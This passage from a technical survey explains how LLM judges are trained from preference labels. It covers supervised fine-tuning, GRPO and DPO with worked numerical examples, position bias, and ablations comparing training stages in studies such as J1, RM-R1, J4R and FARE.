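where O is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and Q is the quality of the rationale. With Q between 0 and 1 and λ at 0.5, a correct verdict with a weak rationale (Q = 0.2) scores 0.73 and one with a strong rationale (Q = 0.8) scores 0.93. A wrong verdict with a perfect rationale scores only 0.33. Correct verdicts therefore always rank above wrong ones, and the quality of the rationale decides between the correct ones. The best judgement becomes a target for supervised fine-tuning, and cases with only wrong verdicts are dropped. The method is only as good as the measure of Q, which now has to separate sound reasons from plausible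 ones.

### Repeating the process in FARE

A judge can also learn from judgements it wrote itself. According to *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, the Self-Taught Evaluator judges synthetic pairs, trains on the judgements that match the intended label, and repeats the process. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) uses a similar method to train judges of answers about images. In one version, the model's own majority answer to a question determines which response counts as better, so the method needs no outside label.

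Xu and colleagues used this approach on a far larger scale for FARE, a pair of judges with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. They wanted to avoid training on a teacher's writing, which differs from the judge's own, and reinforcement learning, which they thought would take too much computation for millions of examples. A third of their 2.5 million training examples are pairwise comparisons. In the others, the judge grades a single answer, checks it for correctness or finds the faulty step in a solution. About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets with labels from people and leading models. For the rest, they used programs to insert errors or compared the output of 12 models with known solutions.

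In each round, the current judge wrote four judgements for every example in a fresh batch. Xu and colleagues discarded examples with no correct verdict and kept one randomly chosen correct judgement for each of the others. They then trained the judge on these examples in order, from those it had got right all four times to those it had got right only once. Unlike the DeepSeek-GRM filter, theirs kept the easy cases. The updated judge then judged the next batch. The full set is enough for about 50 rounds with the smaller model, which used batches of 50,000, and about 10 with the larger, which used batches of 250,000.

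Xu and colleagues found the finished version of Qwen3-8B hard to train further, so they built the smaller judge from the base version, which they first fine-tuned on filtered judgements from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The larger judge started directly from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

They also removed the rationale from 40% of the smaller judge's training targets and 60% of the larger one's, and changed those prompts to ask only for a verdict. This strengthens the direct training signal from the verdict, which a long rationale weakens, and lets users skip the rationale when speed matters. On five pairwise benchmarks, the smaller judge averaged 69.2% without a rationale and 66.0% with one, while the larger judge averaged 72.1% without and 72.6% with. Training a judge to write rationales therefore does not guarantee that writing them will improve its verdicts, at least for a small model.

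### Whether imitation is enough

One objection to supervised learning is that it doesn't train the judge to recover from its own mistakes. During training, the judge predicts each token after a correct beginning that someone else wrote or a filter approved, but in use it continues from its own text. If it miscounts Answer A as having 14 words, it has had no training examples of catching and correcting such an error. Sampling the training judgements from the judge itself, as in FARE, reduces the mismatch in style, but the filter still removes the judgements that went wrong.

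Chen and colleagues add a formal argument about shortcuts. Imagine a judge that prefers the answer with more detail, a rule that often agrees with sound judgement. Let ε be the share of filtered training examples on which the shortcut and the sound rule disagree, d the share among rejected examples, and α the share of examples that pass the filter. The share of disagreements in the unfiltered data, δ, then satisfies

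δ − ε = (1 − α)(d − ε)

If the shortcut fails more often among rejected examples, d is greater than ε and the filtered data understate the problem. Suppose 80% of examples pass, and the rules disagree on 2% of those and 22% of the rejected ones. They then disagree on 6% of all examples. Giving up the shortcut improves accuracy by two percentage points on the filtered data and by six on the full data, so reinforcement learning on the full data rewards correcting it more.

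The argument fits rejection sampling better than it fits *RM-R1*. Chen and colleagues had o3 repair the quarter of cases that Claude got wrong instead of discarding them, so the inputs on which a shortcut fails stayed in the training set. They also suggest that a small supervised set may contain no disagreements. With 8,700 examples, that is likely only if disagreements are very rare. If they occur once in 10,000 examples, there is about a 42% chance that the set contains none, but if they occur in 2% of examples, the set is almost certain to contain some.

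Reinforcement learning also cannot remove a shortcut that always agrees with the labels. Chen and colleagues found one in about 30% of the Skywork collection, where the rejected answers consistently contained a chat-formatting marker and the preferred answers did not. A judge could have reached the labelled verdict on all of those pairs by looking for the marker, and either training method would have encouraged this. Chen and colleagues removed the affected data.

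*JudgeLRM* offers more direct evidence that imitation has limits. Chen, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on JudgeLM's data and tested it on PandaLM's human-labelled comparisons, which they divided into five categories by the kind of app each request related to. They had a model rate how much reasoning each comparison required on a scale of 1 to 10, and counted those rated 5 or more as demanding. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall.

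| Category | Demanding comparisons | F1 before | F1 after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 6.7% | 59.7 | 74.9 | 15.2 |
| Social and professional networks | 11.5% | 50.1 | 58.4 | 8.4 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 44.1 | 58.1 | 14.1 |
| Everyday tasks | 24.2% | 57.2 | 60.8 | 3.6 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 57.0 | 62.5 | 5.6 |

Fine-tuning helped in all five categories, but the gains tended to be smaller where a larger share of the comparisons was demanding. A linear fit explains 53% of the variation in gains. With only five data points, a trend at least this strong would appear about one time in six even if there were no real relationship. Each category also contains fewer than 200 comparisons.

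Another possible explanation is that JudgeLM's training targets put the two scores before the reasons, so the reasons cannot influence the verdict. In one example, the fine-tuned judge gave two sets of study notes on American history 5 each, then commented on repetition. All three human annotators had preferred the second set, a list of dated events, to the first, a vague and repetitive paragraph. Supervised learning on verdicts followed by reasons may therefore do little for demanding comparisons, but the study did not test judges that learn to reason first, as those in *RM-R1* and FARE do.

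FARE's results are evidence that imitation can improve reasoning. On JudgeBench, the larger judge's position-consistent accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 59.4% for its starting model. Across the pairwise benchmarks, it was also more likely to give the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Its largest gain, 15 points, was on When2Call, a test of tool use, but the training data included preference pairs from the same project.

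Xu and colleagues also report that FARE outperforms several judges trained with reinforcement learning, but the judges started from different models. FARE's larger judge started from gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to teach that model to reason, so FARE's supervised training did not have to. Even before FARE's training, gpt-oss-20b scored 59.4% on JudgeBench, about the same as the 60.0% scored by the 70-billion-parameter judge from *J1*.

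## How reinforcement learning uses comparison labels

A preference label is all that reinforcement learning needs. A program compares the judge's verdict with the label, and the outcome becomes the reward.

The prompt tells the judge to end with the letter of its choice in a fixed format, and a program extracts that letter and ignores the rest of the text. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, note that a pairwise verdict has only two possible values, which makes judging a natural setting for methods developed on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. However, the program checks the judge's verdict against a label that, unlike the correct answer to a mathematics problem, may record an annotator's taste or mistake.

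*RM-R1* defines the goal as maximising the judge's expected accuracy on the training pairs, meaning the share of its verdicts that match the labels. Checking a verdict against its label shows only whether it is right or wrong, so the result gives no direction in which to adjust the judge's parameters. Reinforcement learning instead makes each whole judgement more or less probable depending on its reward.

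### One GRPO step on the council notice

Most of these judges are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of judgements for the same input and compares each one's reward with the group's average. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average as its estimate instead.

Suppose the judge writes eight judgements of the two summaries of the council notice. Five choose Answer B, the labelled answer, and three choose Answer A. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each judgement then receives an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group:

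advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

The five correct judgements each get an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77, and the three wrong ones each get (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29. The advantage applies to every token in the judgement, so training makes every token in the correct judgements more probable, including those in any miscounts, and every token in the wrong ones less probable.

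If a share p of the group is correct, the advantages are √((1 − p)/p) for correct judgements and −√(p/(1 − p)) for wrong ones. A single correct judgement among eight gets +2.65, while the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. The large advantage helps on hard pairs, where correct judgements are rare, but does harm on mislabelled pairs. If the annotator had marked Answer A by mistake and seven of the eight judgements chose B, the one that chose A would get +2.65.

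When all eight judgements agree, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (In *JudgeLRM*, Chen and colleagues add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The judge learns nothing from the label, whether the whole group was right or wrong. The chance that a group of G independent judgements contains both outcomes is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the judge gets a pair right 90% of the time, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong judgements is 41% with five judgements, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. Larger groups let the judge learn more from easy and very hard pairs, but need more computation. Xu and colleagues tried several group sizes for J4R, a judge with 7 billion parameters. On ReasoningJudgeBench, their own test of 1,483 pairs, its position-consistent accuracy was about 41% with groups of 16 or 24, and about 45% with groups of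 32 or 64.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

GRPO limits how far each update can move the judge. For a judgement of T tokens with advantage A, training maximises

(1/T) Σₜ [min(rₜA, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β KLₜ]

averaged over the group. The ratio rₜ is the probability of token t under the current judge, divided by its probability under the version that sampled the judgement. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. J4R uses an ε of 0.2.

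Suppose the token "19" in a correct judgement had a probability of 0.40 when the judge wrote it. Because A is positive, raising that probability raises the objective, but only until it reaches 0.48, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that, the clipped term is constant, so raising the probability further has no effect on the objective. In a wrong judgement, lowering a token's probability raises the objective only until the probability has fallen by a fifth. Because the objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, later updates can still undo an update that made a wrong judgement more probable.

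Clipping has no effect immediately after sampling, when all the ratios are 1. It matters later because developers use one set of samples for several updates. Xu and colleagues, for example, sample in batches of 256 and update in batches of 128, so the judge has already changed by the time it learns from the later samples.

Dividing by T has the side effect of penalising each token in a wrong 500-token judgement a fifth as much as each token in a wrong 100-token judgement, because both judgements receive the same total penalty. A variant called DR-GRPO changes this normalisation and drops the division by the standard deviation.

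The last term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the judge's token probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model:

KL = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / p_ref(v))

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens v. The reference is usually the judge as it was before reinforcement learning. If the reference gave a verdict of B a probability of 0.6 and the current judge gives it 0.9, the divergence at that token is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The weight β decides how much this counts. At 0.01, the value that Whitehouse and colleagues chose for their 8-billion-parameter J1 judge, the penalty for that token is about 0.002, which is tiny next to advantages of around 1. J4R's weight is a hundred times smaller still.

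The penalty may still matter, because it applies to every token throughout training. Without it, the smaller J1 judge's score on RM-Bench fell from 73.4% to 69.8%, although its other scores changed by less than a point. For the 70-billion-parameter judge, Whitehouse and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero to encourage exploration.

### Rewards for verdicts, format and strength

Under the standard GRPO formula, J1's rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same advantages as *RM-R1*'s rewards of 1 and −1, because subtracting the mean removes any shift in the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of scale. With rewards of 1 and −1, the council notice group has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.968, so the advantages are again +0.77 and −1.29.

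When Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, J1's score rose by 2.9 points on JudgeBench and fell by 2.6 on RM-Bench and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval. Unless their implementation departs from the standard formula, these differences reflect chance variation between training runs and show how large that variation can be. Other changes of a few points in a single run may also be due to chance, including the drop on RM-Bench without the KL penalty.

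Many recipes also reward the judge for following the required format. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this reward on J1 and found no noticeable benefit, with no score changing by more than 1.7 points. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference for RM-R1 either, and suggest that the judge had already learned the format in its supervised stage. That cannot explain the J1 result, because J1 had no supervised stage.

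*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. Its judges lose 0.5 from their reward for a badly formatted judgement. Removing this penalty lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 90.5% to 79.4% for a 32-billion-parameter judge and from 85.3% to 81.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Those judges had learned from 707 example judgements before reinforcement learning, so prior practice with the format does not by itself determine whether the penalty helps. One difference is that Think-J's format is more demanding, since the judge must also state how strongly it prefers the chosen answer.

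Normalisation can magnify the effect of a small format reward. Suppose all eight judgements choose B, but a formatting error lowers the reward of one by 0.5. The rewards are then no longer equal, and the faulty judgement gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a lone wrong verdict would get. J4R adds 0.5 for a well-formatted judgement and subtracts 0.5 for a badly formatted one. A correct verdict in a bad format therefore gets the same reward, 0.5, as a wrong verdict in a good format.

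Think-J also uses the preference strengths that annotators recorded in HelpSteer2, adding a term based on the gap between predicted and recorded strength. A small weight on this term raised the larger judge's RewardBench accuracy from 89.5% to 90.5% but lowered the smaller judge's from 85.3% to 84.5%. A larger weight reduced accuracy to 74.8% for the larger judge and 78.3% for the smaller one. Huang and colleagues kept the strength scale to three levels because they had seen judges drift towards extreme scores during training.

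### The J1 recipe

Whitehouse and colleagues took instruction-tuned Llama models and trained them directly with reinforcement learning on their 22,000 synthetic pairs. They prompted the judge to set out criteria, compare the answers in detail and, when helpful, write a reference answer. For each input, they sampled five judgements at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The judgements' length settled at around 500 tokens during training.

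Little else in the recipe seems to matter much. Results were similar when the prompt made the judge plan its evaluation before carrying it out, and when the judge scored both answers instead of naming the better one. But an entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable text, made judgements longer and more repetitive and lowered every benchmark score. Whitehouse and colleagues chose among versions of the judge by their accuracy on RewardBench, so J1's scores on that benchmark are probably slightly inflated.

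### Position bias in training

If the better answer comes first in half of the training pairs, a judge can earn half of the available reward by always choosing the first answer. GRPO may fail to correct this even when each pair appears in both orders. If GRPO samples eight judgements for each order, all eight are right when the better answer comes first and wrong when it comes second. Every judgement in a group then gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing.

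Real judges are rarely this extreme, but the problem gets worse on harder questions. Xu and colleagues tested 11 judges on three benchmarks of ordinary answers and on JudgeBench, and found that verdicts changed with the order of the answers far more often on JudgeBench's reasoning problems. They interpret this as a sign that the judges were guessing. Some of the judges had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

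The usual remedies for position bias are to balance the data, so that the preferred response appears equally often in each position, or to include every pair in both orders. J1 includes both orders and places them in the same batch, which allowed Whitehouse and colleagues to test a stricter reward that gives 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. The table gives the results for the smaller judge on the part of PPE where a program determined the correct answer.

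| Training | Average accuracy over the two orders | Right in both orders | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair in one random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Each pair in both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, with reward only if both are right | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

The stricter reward made the judge more consistent but no better at telling good answers from bad. Training on both orders with the ordinary reward made little difference on this benchmark, although it helped on the much smaller JudgeBench. J1's main published results come from judges trained this way.

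J4R instead changes how the advantage is calculated. Xu and colleagues' method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), treats the two orders as equivalent versions of one starting point. The judge writes half of its judgements for each order. Each judgement's advantage is the sum of a local part, which compares it with judgements of the same order, and a global part, which compares it with all judgements from both orders.

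Suppose the judge tends to pick whichever summary comes first. It writes four judgements with the short summary first, all correct, and four with the long summary first, only one of them correct. That again makes five correct out of eight.

| Order and outcome | Local part | Global part | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary first, correct | 0 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Long summary first, correct | +1.73 | +0.77 | +2.51 |
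| Long summary first, wrong | −0.58 | −1.29 | −1.87 |

The global part strengthens the correction in the order where the judge does badly. It also helps in the extreme case above, where a judge that always chose the first summary would get a global advantage of +1 in one order and −1 in the other. Ordinary GRPO would give that judge an advantage of zero in both orders.

Xu and colleagues compared training methods by applying each to the same existing judge, CompassJudger-7B. They used about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to logic and mathematics problems, so the labels came from answer keys. The first two columns below show their results on ReasoningJudgeBench, where C is the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders and S is the share for which the judge made the same choice in both. The third column is average accuracy in a single order, calculated as C + (1 − S)/2.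 This formula works if every verdict is readable, because a judge whose choice changes with the order is right in exactly one of the two orders.

| Training | Right in both orders | Same choice in both orders | Average accuracy in one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CompassJudger-7B) | 37.7% | 68.6% | 53.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.0% | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| DPO | 38.8% | 69.7% | 54.0% |
| GRPO, balanced orders | 41.3% | 75.5% | 53.6% |
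| GRPO, each pair in both orders | 42.0% | 78.0% | 53.0% |
| EIS-GRPO | 45.0% | 80.5% | 54.8% |

EIS-GRPO did best on the benchmark's own measure and took half as long to train as GRPO with every pair in both orders. But nearly all of its gain over the starting model is in consistency. Accuracy in a single order rose by only 1.4 points, which could be chance with 1,483 pairs. The pattern is the same on JudgeBench, where position-consistent accuracy rose from 49.1% to 56.9% and single-order accuracy from 64.7% to 66.3%. Consistency is still useful to anyone who can run the judge only once on each pair, because it makes the verdict depend less on an arbitrary choice of order. But the gain in consistency is weaker evidence that the judge understands reasoning better. With the global part alone, the judge scored about the same as before training.

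### Pointwise judges from pairwise labels

Pointwise judges score each answer separately, which avoids position bias altogether. Pairwise labels don't include target scores, so to train a pointwise judge from them, Whitehouse and colleagues had it score each answer from 0 to 10 and gave both judgements a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scored higher. For example, if the preferred short summary gets 7 and the long one gets 6, both judgements earn the reward, but if both summaries get 9, neither judgement does.

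The smaller pointwise J1 judge ranked 53.8% of the PPE correctness pairs correctly, compared with 43.9% for the best pairwise version when it had to be right in both orders. Part of this lead comes from how the measure counts pairs without a clear winner. The pointwise judge gave equal scores to 9.4% of pairs, which all counted as errors. Settling them by coin toss would give it 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judges' average accuracy over the two orders. The two formats seem about equally good at identifying the better answer, but the pointwise judge fails to pick a clear winner less often. Averaging 32 sampled scores for each answer raised its accuracy to 60.7%, partly by breaking ties. Whitehouse and colleagues later added a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on both formats together.

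J1's pointwise reward is noisy because a reasonable score for one answer can go unrewarded when the score sampled for the other happens to be off. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this noise by having the judge write several judgements of each answer and comparing each score with the other answer's average. A judgement of the preferred answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and a judgement of the rejected answer earns one if its score is below the preferred answer's average.

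Suppose four judgements give the short summary 8, 7, 6 and 5, for an average of 6.5, and four give the long one 7, 6, 6 and 5, for an average of 6. The scores of 8 and 7 for the short summary earn a reward, as do the two 6s and the 5 for the long one. The reward can be fixed or grow with the gap. A judgement also loses 0.5 for incorrect tags and 1 for an invalid score.

PaTaRM writes criteria for each request before scoring, and learns from part of the Skywork collection, whose labels come from both people and models. Jian and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on the same data, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The scalar model scored higher than PaTaRM on RewardBench (86.3% vs. 84.3%) but much lower on RM-Bench (70.3% vs. 78.7%).

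### DPO on pairs of judgements

GRPO is an online method, since the judge keeps writing new judgements as it learns. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is offline, and here its fixed pairs consist of one preferred judgement (j⁺) and one rejected judgement (j⁻). Both judgements in a pair concern the same request x, which here includes the two answers. The loss is

−ln sigmoid(β [ln(p(j⁺|x) / p_ref(j⁺|x)) − ln(p(j⁻|x) / p_ref(j⁻|x))])

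where p is the probability under the current judge and p_ref the probability under a fixed reference, usually the judge before DPO. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss of a scalar reward model. The difference is that the two items are judgements instead of answers, and each one's score is the change in its log probability since training began.

For the council notice, the judge might count the words and choose B in j⁺, and praise the dates and choose A in j⁻. The current judge starts out identical to the reference, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log probability of j⁺ by 2 and lowers that of j⁻ by 3. With β at 0.1, the sigmoid's input is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. But the loss would be the same if the log probability of j⁺ had fallen by 5 and that of j⁻ by 10, which would leave the judge less likely to write either.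 Developers therefore often add a small supervised loss on j⁺. When Huang and colleagues removed this term from Think-J's offline method, RewardBench accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.2% for a Llama model and from 83.3% to 82.5% for a Qwen model.

Methods differ mainly in where the preferred and rejected judgements come from. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Con-J, a judge trained on its own judgements. The starting model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, judges each pair of answers eight times. Correct judgements become preferred examples, and those with a wrong or missing verdict become rejected ones. Each input provides at most four pairs of preferred and rejected judgements.

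When all the sampled judgements for an input agree, they provide no contrast to learn from, as in GRPO. Ye and colleagues therefore also give the model a verdict and have it write a judgement supporting it, once for the correct verdict and once for the wrong one. This guarantees a pair for every input, but the judgements argue for a conclusion the model was given.

Con-J was tested on private datasets, with about 120,000 pairs for creative writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. One human annotator labelled each pair and a second verified the label.

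| Version | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Supervised loss on correct judgements only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| DPO without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Full Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Training on correct judgements alone barely helped. Ye and colleagues suggest that imitation mainly teaches the wording that judgements have in common. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors, so Answer 2 is better" can be correct for one pair of answers, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped can be correct for another. The DPO loss depends on the difference between a correct and an incorrect judgement of the same pair, so wording that appears in both contributes much less.

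A second recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning and then applies DPO. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers in both orders. Each pair had a label marking the better answer, taken either from correctness checks on mathematics solutions or from existing preference datasets. When GPT-4o chose the answer labelled as better both times, its judgements became supervised training data. The other pairs were treated as harder and used for DPO. The fine-tuned judge wrote six judgements of each, and those that agreed with the label became the preferred examples and the rest the rejected ones. The 32-billion-parameter judge reached 92.7% on RewardBench after both stages, compared with 87.7% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Doubling the DPO data from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs brought no clear improvement.

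SFR-Judge applies DPO on the largest scale, with 680,000 training pairs. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built three types of pairs for it. The first contrasts whole critiques, the second contrasts verdicts alone, and the third is meant to teach the judge what good and bad answers contain. The training tasks include comparing pairs of answers, grading single answers and classifying them. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), SFR-Judge also adds a supervised loss to the DPO loss.

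In *FairJudge*, a stronger teacher model writes the preferred judgement and the current judge writes the rejected one. This brings in knowledge that the judge lacks, but if the teacher has a recognisable style, the judge can reduce the loss by learning to favour that style without learning to choose better. Con-J avoids this problem by sampling both judgements from one model with the same prompt.

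### Online and offline training compared

Online training has a clear theoretical advantage because the judge always learns from mistakes it currently makes. In DPO, the judge learns from an earlier version's judgements, which may contain mistakes it no longer makes. But DPO is simpler to run and needs less compute, and developers can repeat it with fresh samples.

The most direct comparison is between J1 and EvalPlanner, an earlier judge from an overlapping group of researchers. Both used Llama models of the same sizes and were trained on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs, but EvalPlanner was trained with two rounds of DPO and J1 with GRPO. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the better response with the two responses shown in either order.

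| Benchmark | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 55.5% | 60.3% | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| PPE, correctness | 53.0% | 59.2% | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| RewardBench | 83.0% | 85.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.1% | 73.4% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench | 30.2% | 42.0% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval | 45.3% | 48.3% | 65.4% | 69.3% |

J1 leads EvalPlanner by an average of 5.6 points with the smaller model and 1.8 with the larger. The prompt is unlikely to explain the lead, since J1 did about as well with a prompt in EvalPlanner's style. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the difference to online training, but the two projects may also have differed in tuning and in the amount of computation. The lead also depends on the measure. When the smaller judges had to choose correctly with the responses in both orders on the PPE correctness pairs,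 J1 scored 39.1% and EvalPlanner 37.3%. EvalPlanner was more consistent, changing its verdict when the order changed in 25.7% of cases, compared with 36.8% for J1.

In Think-J, Huang and colleagues trained the same models both ways on human labels from HelpSteer2, after the same short supervised stage, so the two methods can be compared within one project. Their offline method uses a second model, called a critic, which is given the opposite of the judge's verdict and writes a rationale for it. The critic's text becomes the rejected judgement if the judge was right, and the preferred one if the judge was wrong.

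| Method | Llama-3-8B, RewardBench | Qwen2.5-7B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, DPO with a supervised loss | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| Online, GRPO | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| Online, Reinforce++ | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| Online, PPO | 73.2% | 79.8% |

GRPO beat DPO, the offline method, by 0.9 and 2.0 points, though the 0.9-point margin could be due to chance. The choice of online algorithm made a larger difference, since PPO did far worse than DPO with the Llama model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the extra model that PPO trains to predict rewards, which they think makes learning less stable. The reported PPO scores for Qwen are identical to a supervised baseline's in every category, which suggests a copying error, so only the Llama result is good evidence about PPO.

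Repeating the offline method did not reliably close the gap. On HelpSteer2, the Llama judge scored 83.2%, 82.5% and 83.2% over three rounds. On HH-RLHF, an older and noisier set of human preferences, it improved from 77.3% to 78.9%. Huang and colleagues' best result for the Llama judge on HH-RLHF is 81.1%, so it must come from online training.

The DPO result in the J4R comparison is less useful here because Xu and colleagues changed the source of the training text as well as the algorithm. They took both the preferred and the rejected judgements from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The DPO-trained judge scored 46.6% on JudgeBench, below the 49.1% of the judge they started from, and they suspect that the unfamiliar text partly explains the drop.

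## What each training stage contributes

Either stage can train a judge on its own, so whether to run both depends on how much the second adds. Measuring this requires comparing four versions of the same starting model: one with neither stage, one with supervised learning only, one with reinforcement learning only, and one with supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning. Three studies report results for all four versions, and a fourth reports results for two.

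| Study and starting model | Measure | Neither | Supervised only | Reinforcement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Oliveira and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Average of five medical tasks | 75% | 79% | 69% | 81% |
| Liu and colleagues (DeepSeek-GRM), Gemma-2-27B | Average of four benchmarks | 66.1% | 68.8% | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| Chen and colleagues (*RM-R1*), Qwen-2.5-32B | RewardBench | 85.8% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
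| *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Qwen3-8B | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (100 = perfect) | – | – | 86.0 | 89.3 |

Training with both stages gave the best result in every row, but each stage's contribution varied. In *RM-R1*, reinforcement learning accounts for 5.0 of the 5.6 points gained. In the medical study, reinforcement learning alone lowered the judge's score by 6 points and supervised learning alone raised it by 4, but the two together raised it by 6. For DeepSeek-GRM, the stages gained 2.7 and 2.6 points separately but only 3.8 together, so their benefits partly overlap.

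### Four versions of a medical judge

De Oliveira and colleagues took their labels from scoring formulas and collected no new human judgements. For the supervised stage, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote judgements, and they kept about 48,000 that had the right format and agreed with the label. For reinforcement learning, they used about 27,000 pairs with J1's reward and settings. They then tested each version on about 3,100 new pairs from the same five tasks, taking the majority of three verdicts on each pair.

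Two of the tasks involve partly correct answers. In PICO, an answer lists the population, intervention, comparison and outcomes of a clinical trial. One pair of nearly identical lists scored 0.26 and 0.21 out of 1 because one named an inhaler "Turbuhaler" and the other "Turbuhaler device". In MedCalc, an answer fills in the values for a clinical formula, and a pair may differ only in giving the patient's adjusted weight as 52.35 or 52.7 kg. The other three tasks are exam questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

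| Task | Pairs | Neither | Supervised only | Reinforcement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICO | 187 | 84% | 88% | 78% | 94% |
| MedCalc | 839 | 65% | 71% | 57% | 75% |
| MedBullets | 308 | 69% | 72% | 63% | 73% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 79% | 82% | 71% | 78% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 79% | 83% | 74% | 84% |
| Average of the five tasks | | 75% | 79% | 69% | 81% |
| All pairs counted equally | 3,107 | 75% | 79% | 67% | 79% |

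De Oliveira and colleagues average the five tasks, which gives the 187 PICO pairs as much weight as the 1,273 MedQA pairs. The last row, calculated from the rows above it, instead weights every pair equally. On that average, the judge trained with both stages and the one trained with supervised learning alone tie at 78.6%. Adding reinforcement learning after the supervised stage raised the score by six points on PICO and four on MedCalc but lowered it by four on MedQA.

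The gains on the first two tasks look solid. When de Oliveira and colleagues divided those pairs into three levels of difficulty, the second stage added four points at every level, from 65% to 69% on the hardest pairs and from 86% to 90% on the easiest. The second stage also made the judge slightly more consistent. Over three attempts, the gap between the share of pairs it got right at least once and the share it got right every time was 8 points before training, 6 after supervised learning and 5 after both stages.

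Reinforcement learning alone lowered accuracy on all five tasks, and the drop was statistically significant on four. De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that a medical judge needs some knowledge of medicine before reinforcement learning can help.

### Ablations of DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1

Liu and colleagues were surprised by how well DeepSeek-GRM performed without supervised learning as a cold start. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone had no training on example judgements, though it had already been trained on general instructions. On PPE's human votes, accuracy was 61.8% with neither stage, 63.2% with reinforcement learning alone, 64.1% with supervised learning alone and 64.7% with both.

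These scores come from greedy decoding, in which the judge always writes its most probable next token. When Liu and colleagues instead sampled one judgement at a temperature of 0.5, adding reinforcement learning to the supervised stage raised the overall average only from 67.8% to 67.9%. When they added up the scores from eight sampled judgements, the gain was larger, from 69.3% to 70.6%. They had designed the reinforcement learning stage to make repeated sampling more useful, and it seems to have done so.

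In *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. About a tenth of their training pairs come from HelpSteer2's human annotators, and most of the rest are synthetic or labelled by models.

| Version | RewardBench | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 85.8% | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, plain prompt | 89.5% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% |
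| The same, with written criteria | 90.1% | 93.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| The same, after classifying the request | 90.8% | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 91.4% | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% |

Chen and colleagues read this as evidence that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but the table gives that conclusion only weak support. Improving the prompt added 1.3 points, and distillation added another 0.6. All of that 0.6 comes from the ordinary chat category, where the three-point difference amounts to about 11 verdicts out of 358 pairs. The judge without distillation did better on reasoning. The last two versions also had different rewards, since Chen and colleagues rewarded correct formatting only in the versions without distillation.

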